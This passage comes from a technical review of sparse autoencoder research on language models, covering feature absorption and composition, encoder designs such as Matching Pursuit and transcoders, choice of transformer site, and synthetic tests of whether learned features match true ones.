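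The penalty is also meant to reduce composition, in which an SAE merges independent features such as "red" and "square" into one latent for red squares. To measure this, the researchers train a small second SAE on the decoder columns. The composition rate is high if the second SAE can rebuild the columns well from a few shared parts. The table gives their results at layer 20 of two models, with an L0 of 70.

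| Model | Design | Explained variance | Absorption rate | Composition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.490 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.323 |
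| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.316 |

OrtSAE had less than half of BatchTopK's absorption rate, and its explained variance was only 0.007 lower. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, but their explained variance was 0.03 to 0.05 lower than BatchTopK's. At layer 12 of Gemma, where Korznikov and colleagues ran most of their tests, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% relative to BatchTopK. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for all three designs.

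The absorption figures are the most convincing, because the penalty doesn't act on them directly. Composition is closer to what the penalty trains for, since directions with little in common are hard to rebuild from shared parts. The paper also reports that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features, meaning that 9% of its latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE latent. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would almost certainly pass that test too, so passing it doesn't show that the extra latents match anything in the model.

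The penalty may also push apart directions that really are similar. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, neighbouring features had a cosine similarity of 0.31, so a dictionary with more orthogonal directions would have been wrong. *C²R* (2026) makes its penalty depend on both how strongly latents fire and how similar their directions are, partly to protect rare latents. Adding this penalty to OrtSAE improved results further.

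### Whether there is one correct set of units

Some researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the true list of a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller parts).

One study tested completeness by moving latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, using SAEs on GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents reduced the narrower SAE's error because they carried information it lacked. Others duplicated information it already had, so adding them increased the error and they could only replace similar latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". The 768-latent SAE was therefore incomplete, as was the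 narrower SAE at each doubling of width tested, up to 12,288 latents.

One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on its decoder columns. A second SAE with 2,304 latents, trained on an SAE with 49,152, rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from parts that stood for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. OrtSAE's developers later used the same method to measure composition.

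A wide SAE can make its activations sparser by learning a latent for each combination of features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. An early forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that an L1 penalty could favour common combinations over individual features.

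The experiment shows that the Einstein latent contains more general parts, but it doesn't rule out a part specific to Einstein that the language model does represent. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the rest may include such a part. A latent that had absorbed "scientist" and "German" would produce the same result.

Even at a fixed width, SAEs do not learn a unique set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the latents of separately trained SAEs and found two distinct groups, those with a close counterpart in the other SAE and those with none. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, so each SAE had probably missed some meaningful features.

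*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* defends the idea that there is a true list of features. It argues that if atomic features exist, SAEs of increasing width should recover a growing set of stable latents. They did so in two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. This is compatible with the results of Leask and colleagues, since some latents may persist at every width while others split, merge or depend on the training run. But a stable latent could also reflect a bias that all the SAEs share, because sparsity pushes them all towards the same combinations.

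Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very wide SAEs. They suggest trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

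## Encoders more powerful than a single linear layer

Nearly all the designs so far use a single linear layer as the encoder, which computes each latent's pre-activation without regard to the strengths of the others. But when two directions overlap, the right strength for one depends on the strength of the other. Classical sparse coding methods handle this by recomputing the remaining error several times for each input and using it to adjust the strengths. One of them, LISTA, is a neural network whose layers are modeled on the steps of a sparse coding algorithm. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the standard SAE encoder is equivalent to a single LISTA step.

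### The amortisation gap

An SAE uses one trained encoder for every hidden state, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same hidden state. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a linear encoder followed by ReLU can't close this gap for every hidden state if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. This holds even when a slower method could find the right code.

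To see why, suppose the encoder were perfect. When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, latent 1's pre-activation must be 1 and every other latent's must be zero or negative. The same holds for feature 2 and latent 2. Because the encoder is linear, turning on both features adds their pre-activations, so latent 1 gets 1 plus feature 2's contribution. That contribution can't be positive, and if it were negative, latent 1 would be below 1, so it must be zero. By the same reasoning, every feature must contribute zero to every other feature's latent. Each feature then changes only its own latent's pre-activation, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. The argument also applies to JumpReLU and TopK, because they pass on the pre-activations of active latents unchanged.

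The theorem is a worst-case result about exact strengths, so an encoder might still pick the right latents, with nearly the right strengths, on most text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that the error is largest when features are correlated or hierarchical, which is also when hedging and absorption occur.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap's size in language models. It kept a trained dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with an iterative search, which raised the loss recovered by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama 3.2 1B. But these dictionaries were heavily compressed, and the gap was smaller with less compression.

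### Testing larger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues compared several encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched latents to features and measured the correlation between their strengths. When they trained the encoders directly on the true strengths, an MLP with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the linear encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

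When the encoders also had to learn the dictionary, the MLP predicted strengths only slightly better than the SAE, but its dictionary matched the true one about 10% better. Full sparse coding, which optimises a new code for each input, beat the SAE by about 10% on both measures.

The researchers then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The MLP encoder had a slightly lower error than the linear one (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active latents (31 against 36), but more of its latents were dead (22% against 11%). The researchers also used GPT-4o to measure the interpretability of 500 latents per method. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. A high F1 score means that GPT-4o's predictions included most of the activating examples and few others.

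A stronger encoder therefore doesn't have to make latents harder to describe. But the test used only each latent's strongest activations, and the baseline was an L1-trained ReLU SAE, not a newer design. O'Neill and colleagues could not explain the MLP's lead.

### Switch SAEs and attention-based encoders

Some designs change the encoder to reduce computation. In a wide TopK SAE, the encoder takes most of the computation because it must calculate every pre-activation, while the decoder needs only the k active columns. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels et al., 2024) divides the dictionary among several smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. A small router network assigns a probability to each expert and sends the hidden state to the most probable one. The SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability, which gives the router a gradient, and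 an extra loss keeps the experts' workloads about equal. With 24,576 latents and 128 experts, the encoder computes only 192 latents for each hidden state.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute, but did worse at equal width. If two features occur together but belong to different experts, one expert needs a copy of the other's feature to represent both, and 5 to 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate. The table compares explained variance at equal width, with eight experts and k = 64.

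| Hidden state | TopK | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 |

Automated interpretability scores were similar to TopK's at equal compute. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) tries to reduce the duplication by activating several experts at once and choosing the top k latents across all of them.

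*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds an encoder from the attention mechanism that transformers use. The encoder scores each dictionary entry against the hidden state, then applies sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is whatever value makes the remaining activations add up to 1. Scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.4 and activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the top score rises to 2.0, the threshold is 1 and only one latent is active. The number of active latents therefore depends on the input, and there is no k or λ to set.

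This encoder's learned matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so the scores are still a linear function of the hidden state, and only the threshold is new. The activations always sum to 1, so they can't directly record the hidden state's norm.

On GPT-2 small with 3,072 latents, the sparsemax SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for TopK. This comparison is uncertain because the results are listed by width without L0, so the designs may have used different numbers of active latents. The sparsemax SAE's error also rose to 0.038 when the width doubled, then fell to 0.004 when it doubled again, which suggests unstable training. The TopK baseline may have been weak. With 24,576 latents, it changed GPT-2's loss by 1.26, whereas Mudide and colleagues' TopK SAE with the same width and layer recovered 99.4% of the loss.

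### Matching Pursuit

Matching Pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm, departs further from the linear encoder by choosing latents one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used it as the encoder of an SAE. It has no separate encoder matrix and works directly with the decoder columns, here taken to have length 1:

1. Start with the centred hidden state as the remainder.
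2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every decoder column.
3. Select the latent with the largest dot product and add that value to its activation.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution from the remainder.
5. Return to step 2, until k steps are complete.

Suppose the dictionary has directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1), and the hidden state is 2d₁ + d₃ = (2, 0, 1). The first two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

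| Dot product with | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden state | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| The remainder after subtracting 2d₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A TopK encoder that uses the same directions, with k = 2, selects d₁ and d₂. It misses d₃ and counts much of d₁ twice, for a squared error of 3.56. Matching Pursuit also selects d₁ first, but subtracting d₁'s contribution removes the overlap with d₂, so it selects d₃ next and reconstructs the input exactly. A trained TopK encoder could avoid this particular mistake because its rows can differ from the decoder columns, but with more features than dimensions, it can't get every combination right.

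Each step of a Matching Pursuit SAE lowers the squared error or leaves it unchanged. A user can therefore run many more steps than in training without increasing the error, whereas the error rises in TopK SAEs. Costa and colleagues confirmed this on image models and a small language model trained on children's stories. On four image models, Matching Pursuit SAEs also explained more variance than the other designs at similar sparsity.

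They also tested feature recovery on artificial data with 20 features, nine of which could occur only alongside a more general feature. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it but gave features at the same level a negative similarity that the true features did not have. Matching Pursuit recovered the dictionary perfectly when features at the same level had a similarity of 0 or 0.3, but only partly at 0.6. The test had 20 dimensions for its 20 features, so it did not include the crowding that superposition is supposed to cause.

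### Better reconstruction without the true features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested Matching Pursuit under more crowded conditions, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and SAEs of 4,096 latents. Of the five designs tested, Matching Pursuit explained the most variance, but its directions matched the true features poorly and its latents detected them poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. This contrast persisted across variations in the features' correlations, frequencies and hierarchy.

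Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping L0 at 25, which made the same features overlap more. Explained variance fell for the other designs, as expected on a harder problem, but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its F1 score and its match to the true directions got worse. They concluded that Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

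By a rough calculation, with 4,096 random directions in 1,536 dimensions, subtracting the best-fitting one from the remainder removes about 0.9% of the remainder's squared length. In 256 dimensions it removes about 5%, and Matching Pursuit can repeat this at every step. Crowding the same number of latents into fewer dimensions therefore makes it easier to find one that reduces the error even if its feature is absent.

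Results on a language model were similar. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit reconstructed hidden states better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but did worse when classifiers used one or 16 latents to detect concepts. It also had much more absorption, which Costa and colleagues had hoped to reduce. Each Matching Pursuit step takes as much compute as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, and the slower runs took about 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Chanin says the comparison is not rigorous.

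The earlier example of absorption suggests a reason. An ordinary encoder has to learn a special row to keep the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", but Matching Pursuit doesn't. On "short", the merged direction (p + c)/√2 has a larger dot product with the activation than p does (1.41 against 1), so Matching Pursuit selects it first. Subtracting its contribution leaves nothing for the "starts with S" latent to reconstruct.

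### Whether a weak encoder is a useful restraint

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the linear encoder may be hard to beat because it is too weak to exploit accidental overlaps. Bricken and colleagues worried early on that stronger methods might extract features the transformer does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to a linear encoder excessive, since hidden states result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation.

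The Matching Pursuit results support the narrower claim that a more powerful encoder can do harm when training rewards only reconstruction. SynthSAEBench has four features for every latent, so hidden states always contain something the dictionary can't represent properly, and a flexible encoder can fit it with the wrong latents. Stronger encoders did better in O'Neill and colleagues' artificial tests, but most of those tests had as many latents as features. Matching Pursuit also differs from TopK because it encodes with the decoder columns, so encoder strength may not be the only cause of the harm.

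*Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) provides the best evidence against a strict version of the idea. Anthropic's model Claude, working mostly on its own, raised the best F1 score on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97, matching a supervised classifier. The average cosine similarity between latents and features rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of several changes was a LISTA encoder, which computes a code, encodes the remaining error and adds 0.3 times the result to the code before selecting the final latents. This correction contributed a few percentage points. Further correction steps raised explained variance but made the latents match the true features less closely.

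In a related test, a decoder trained on the true activations reached a similarity of about 0.87 at the same width. Accurate codes therefore help an SAE learn better directions, and a weak encoder has no value in itself. But Claude had optimised for a single artificial dataset. On language models, the LISTA encoder failed at the 0.3 setting, and at lower settings its effect was hard to distinguish from noise.

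To refute the idea that a linear encoder's limits are a useful restraint, a stronger encoder would have to recover features better at the same L0, across datasets with different amounts of overlap and in dictionaries with too few latents. It would also have to do better on concept detection and absorption in language models, over several training runs. Researchers could also run Matching Pursuit on the frozen dictionary of an ordinary SAE. If the latents then detected the true features better, the restraint would matter only during training, and researchers could learn a dictionary with a weak encoder and then compute the latents with a strong one.

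## How the place in the transformer changes what is learned

The same SAE design learns different latents depending on which vector it reconstructs. Within a layer, researchers mostly choose the residual stream, the MLP or the attention output.

### What each vector contains

The residual stream is a running sum, so a latent there may represent something that an MLP computed ten layers earlier. The latents show what information is available at that depth, but not which module supplied it. SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) regard this overlap as a waste of training compute. SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different latents from one another.

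The MLP output contains only what one MLP adds to the hidden state at one token, so a latent learned there represents a change to that state. Bricken and colleagues instead used the neuron activations, one step before the output, so each decoder column is a pattern of neurons.

The attention output holds what one layer has gathered from the token's own position and earlier ones. An attention module has several heads. Each head gives every available position a weight and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion, and a final matrix combines the heads' results. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their SAEs just before that matrix, on the heads' results laid end to end. A decoder column then divides into one piece per head, and the share of head k in latent i is

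‖d_i,k‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖ + …)

where d_i,k is the piece that belongs to head k. With the attention weights held fixed, the latent's pre-activation also splits into contributions from each position, so a researcher can see which earlier word made it fire.

### Reconstruction error at the three sites

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and widths range from about 16,000 to a million. Google has since covered the same sites in the Gemma 3 models, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

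The SAEs left roughly the same share of the variance unexplained at each site, but those on the residual stream raised the language model's loss the most. A single module's output is usually small compared with the residual stream it is added to. Suppose it is a tenth as long, and an SAE leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained at either site. The error is then about 45% of the residual stream's length for the SAE on the stream, and 4.5% for the SAE on the module's output. A larger rise in loss therefore doesn't mean that the residual-stream SAE reconstructs its own input less accurately.

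Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, but how much harder depends on the site. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error was near zero at the start of a text and rose quickly at all three sites. It levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention has more information to gather as a text grows, while MLPs do a lot of local work, such as recognising short sequences of words.

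The Qwen3 suite of June 2026 covers instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Throughout, He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web text, and the same learning rate and batch size.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | All three | All three | Residual stream |
| Layers | All | All | First nine |
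| Widths | 16,000 and 65,000 | 16,000 | 65,000 |
| Target L0 | 80 and 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Training tokens | 5 billion | 7 billion | 9 billion |

Training SAEs on an instruction-tuned model instead of its base model may make little difference to the model's loss. On answers written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model, although the base-model SAEs had noticeably higher reconstruction error.

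In the Qwen3 suite, SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's performance better than those on attention outputs. This seems to contradict Gemma Scope, but the measures may differ. He et al. describe theirs as the extent to which the SAE recovers the original performance, but give no formula. If it is the share of the loss recovered, both results can hold. On Gemma-7B, for example, the residual-stream Gated SAEs recovered the largest share of the loss but also increased the loss the most.

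On Qwen3-1.7B's residual stream and MLP outputs, performance recovery was high in the first two layers, dropped sharply in the next three, then gradually improved. On attention outputs, wider SAEs were less stable than narrower ones. He et al. suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause, but they did not test for either. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 generally improved performance recovery but hardly changed explained variance, which a few tokens with very large activations can dominate.

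### What attention latents respond to

Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the attention output of each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. L0 ranged from 3 to 21, and the SAEs recovered 76 to 99% of the loss. The researchers sampled only 30 latents per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable on average. An SAE on layer 6 of the older Gemma-2B had an L0 of 90 and recovered 75% of the loss, and 66% of its sampled latents were interpretable.

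Three kinds of latent kept appearing in the attention SAEs. Some track the wider topic, such as a text about pets, and some track the immediate context, such as being inside a question. Others take part in induction, the continuation of a pattern from earlier in the text. One latent in a two-layer model fires on "black" if "blackboard" has already appeared, and promotes "board" as the next token. In a million tokens, it did not fire in 68 places where the pattern was present, and the researchers found that "board" would have been a bad prediction in all of them. They found hundreds of induction latents and knew of none from MLP SAEs, so they suspect that these latents are unique to attention.

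### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP's output describes what the MLP added but not what in its input caused the addition. A transcoder predicts the output y from the MLP's input x:

ŷ = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ shows what activates a latent, and the matching column of W₂ shows what that latent adds to the output. Researchers can therefore use a transcoder in place of the MLP and trace connections between latents through the weights. A skip transcoder adds a linear function of the input, W_skip x, to the output, so the latents only need to model the rest of the MLP's output.

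Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the same MLPs' outputs. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples, then used the description to make predictions about 50 new texts where the latent fired and 50 where it did not. In the detection test, Llama predicted whether the latent fired on a text. In the fuzzing test, it predicted whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the latent. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for k = 32.

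| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

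Without the shortcut, a transcoder on Pythia-160M kept the gain in interpretability, scoring 85.4% on fuzzing and 78.7% on detection. But it raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did, so the gain in accuracy seems to depend on the shortcut. Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that plain transcoders on Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs at the same L0, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. The shortcut carries part of the output without using any latents, so some of the improved accuracy comes from a component that nobody has interpreted. Transcoders were as prone to absorption as SAEs and about equally good for sparse probing.

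In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether transcoders and SAEs recover an MLP's own units. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which each MLP has 8,192 neurons but only the eight most active can fire on a token. The MLP's output is then a sum of eight known vectors. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, with matching width and k, and found the learned direction closest to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. By a rough calculation, random directions would reach about 0.24.

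The ranking also held for other values of k and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. But the transcoder had an advantage because its equation is almost the same as that of the MLP it was imitating. Ordinary MLPs don't limit how many neurons can fire, so the result may not apply to them.

### From input tokens to output tokens

Latents also change with depth. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured this using only the weights. They compared each latent's encoder row with the token embeddings to see which input tokens it responds to. They then compared its decoder column with the vectors the model uses to score next tokens, to see which tokens it makes more likely. They counted a latent as tied to tokens if its ten best matches were similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominated its scores.

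In Llama 3.1 8B, latents that recognise input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Latents that promote particular output tokens were rare in the first layers and made up over half of those in the last layer. In Gemma 2, the measures of both roles were high at the start and end of the model and lower in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so these measures can't easily separate the two roles.

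The middle layers had fewer latents tied to single tokens, and these layers' latents most influenced what the next attention module attends to. Kissane and colleagues found a similar progression in GPT-2 small's attention heads. Latents in layers 0 to 3 mostly responded to single tokens or pairs of tokens, those in layers 4 to 9 responded to more complex grammar and meaning, and those in the last layers were less abstract again. Latents therefore become more contextual at first, but many late ones are about specific tokens again, this time those the model is about to predict.

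### Deleting single-token latents

A latent that fires on one word is a good test case because it is fairly clear what it should represent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents among 3.9 million in public SAEs for six models. They found 364 in GPT-2 small, including one for "Manhattan", and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer.

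The deletion experiments used a different criterion, based on the decoder. A latent counted as single-token if its decoder column had a cosine above 0.2 with one token's starting vector and its margin over the next-closest token was in the top 1% for its layer. This selects at most about 1% of each layer's latents, so the counts can't show at which depth single-token latents are most common.

The researchers deleted a latent by subtracting its activation times its decoder column from the residual stream wherever it fired in 4,096 texts of 128 tokens. They then ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the token's logit, its score as the next token before the model converts scores into probabilities. As a control, they deleted random latents with similar activation sizes from the same SAE.

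Deleting single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 tests, each of which covered one layer of one model with one set of SAEs. The median change was often tiny. It was −0.0024 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and −0.37 for Llama Scope, a suite of TopK SAEs, on Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the effect may be geometric, since removing a vector that resembles a token's own vector could lower that token's score whatever the latent's role. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the most similar decoder columns they could find as controls. Single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases, but the controls were usually much less aligned with the token than the latents they were matched to. The experiment also measures only the score of the latent's own token, so "necessary" here doesn't mean that removing the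 latent makes the model's predictions worse overall.

Depth changed the kind of damage. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers.

| Model and SAEs | Mean change in logit, first quarter | Mean change in logit, last quarter | Disruption of later layers, first quarter relative to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 16 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 7 times |
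| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times |

Cho and colleagues conclude that early latents matter mainly for the layers that follow, and late ones for the output directly. The evidence supports the claim about late latents well for Gemma but not for Llama 3.1 8B, where the largest change, −1.83, came at layer 1 and the effect was small in the last layers. Support for the claim about early latents is weaker than it appears, because disruption is summed over all later layers. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. That difference alone could explain most of the ratios.

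### Training recipe against activation function

The effect of a deletion also varied with who had trained the SAE. After each deletion, Cho and colleagues read a provisional prediction from the same layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its earlier value. It did for 96 to 98% of latents in Llama Scope, but for only 62 to 71% in Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They take this as a sign that other latents in Llama Scope carry the same information. But the language models differ too. The logit also fell much further on Llama 3.1 8B, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

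Comparisons within one language model are more informative. In 627 cases on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, a BatchTopK SAE and a Gemma Scope SAE had a latent for the same token in the same layer. Deleting the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latent (p = 0.004), and disrupted later layers nearly twice as much. The difference in activation function could explain these results.

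A controlled comparison suggested the opposite. It used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from the same independent developer, all trained on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B with 18,432 latents each. Across 142 matched tokens, deleting JumpReLU latents lowered the token's rank by an average of 311 places, compared with 200 for TopK (p = 0.036).

However, that reversal depends on the measure. The mean change in logit for TopK was −0.152 at k = 25, −0.094 at k = 50, −0.060 at k = 75 and −0.036 at k = 100. For JumpReLU, it stayed near −0.04 at every L0 tested. By this measure, TopK latents did more damage at three of the four settings, and the SAE's sparsity mattered as much as its activation function.

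The stronger evidence that the training recipe matters comes from two sets of SAEs that both use JumpReLU. At layer 1, deleting latents from the independent developer's SAE worsened the token's rank by a median factor of about 4.2, compared with 1.4 for Gemma Scope (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵). This gap is larger than the one between TopK and JumpReLU in the controlled comparison.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the lengths of the decoder columns are part of the reason, since Gemma Scope fixes every column at length 1 and the other SAEs do not. Length can't matter by itself in an ordinary SAE, because one can rescale the columns without changing its outputs. It can matter when the encoder and decoder share weights, as in the independent developer's SAEs. The amount of training could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A difference between SAEs from two public suites is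 therefore weak evidence about their activation functions unless the rest of the training was the same.

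## Whether autoencoders recover the features that are there

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE recovers them. They can instead generate artificial hidden states from features they chose and test whether an SAE recovers those features. They can also train several SAEs on the same language model from different random starting weights and test whether the SAEs learn the same features.

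Neither test is conclusive, because artificial data may lack some property of real hidden states, and SAEs that agree may share a mistake. Failing a test is more informative than passing it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on data built as sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model, whose hidden states may only roughly fit that description.

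### When a sparse code is unique

Good reconstruction would prove that an autoencoder had recovered the features that generated the data if no other dictionary could fit the data as well with equally sparse codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved conditions for this. Suppose each data point combines at most k of the directions that generated the data. The main condition is that two different codes with at most k active entries never give the same point, which requires any 2k of the directions to be linearly independent. The pentagon of features in the first section meets this condition for k = 1. It fails for k = 2 because the point (0.31, 0.95) is both one direction at strength 1 and the sum of two others at strength 1.62 each.

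If the condition holds and there is enough data, any m directions that reconstruct every point exactly, with at most k active at a time, must be the original ones, though their order and scale may differ.

SAEs on language models don't meet these requirements. Their reconstructions are not exact, and their users don't know m or k. The theorem also needs a great deal of data. One version uses k + 1 random points for every possible set of k features, which comes to about 10⁵³ points for 3,200 features with 20 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but then the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

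Later proofs relax some requirements and add others. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, provided that each data point contains few features and each feature is strong enough when present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every active input contains a single feature, but SAEs on language models usually have dozens of active latents per token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn allow a unique sparse code.

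### Recovering 3,200 features from 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on artificial data built from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features turned on independently, about 20 at a time. To favor recovery, the researchers matched the SAEs to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By a rough calculation, the closest of 3,200 random columns would reach only about 0.35.

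In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more.

In the second version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct well. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

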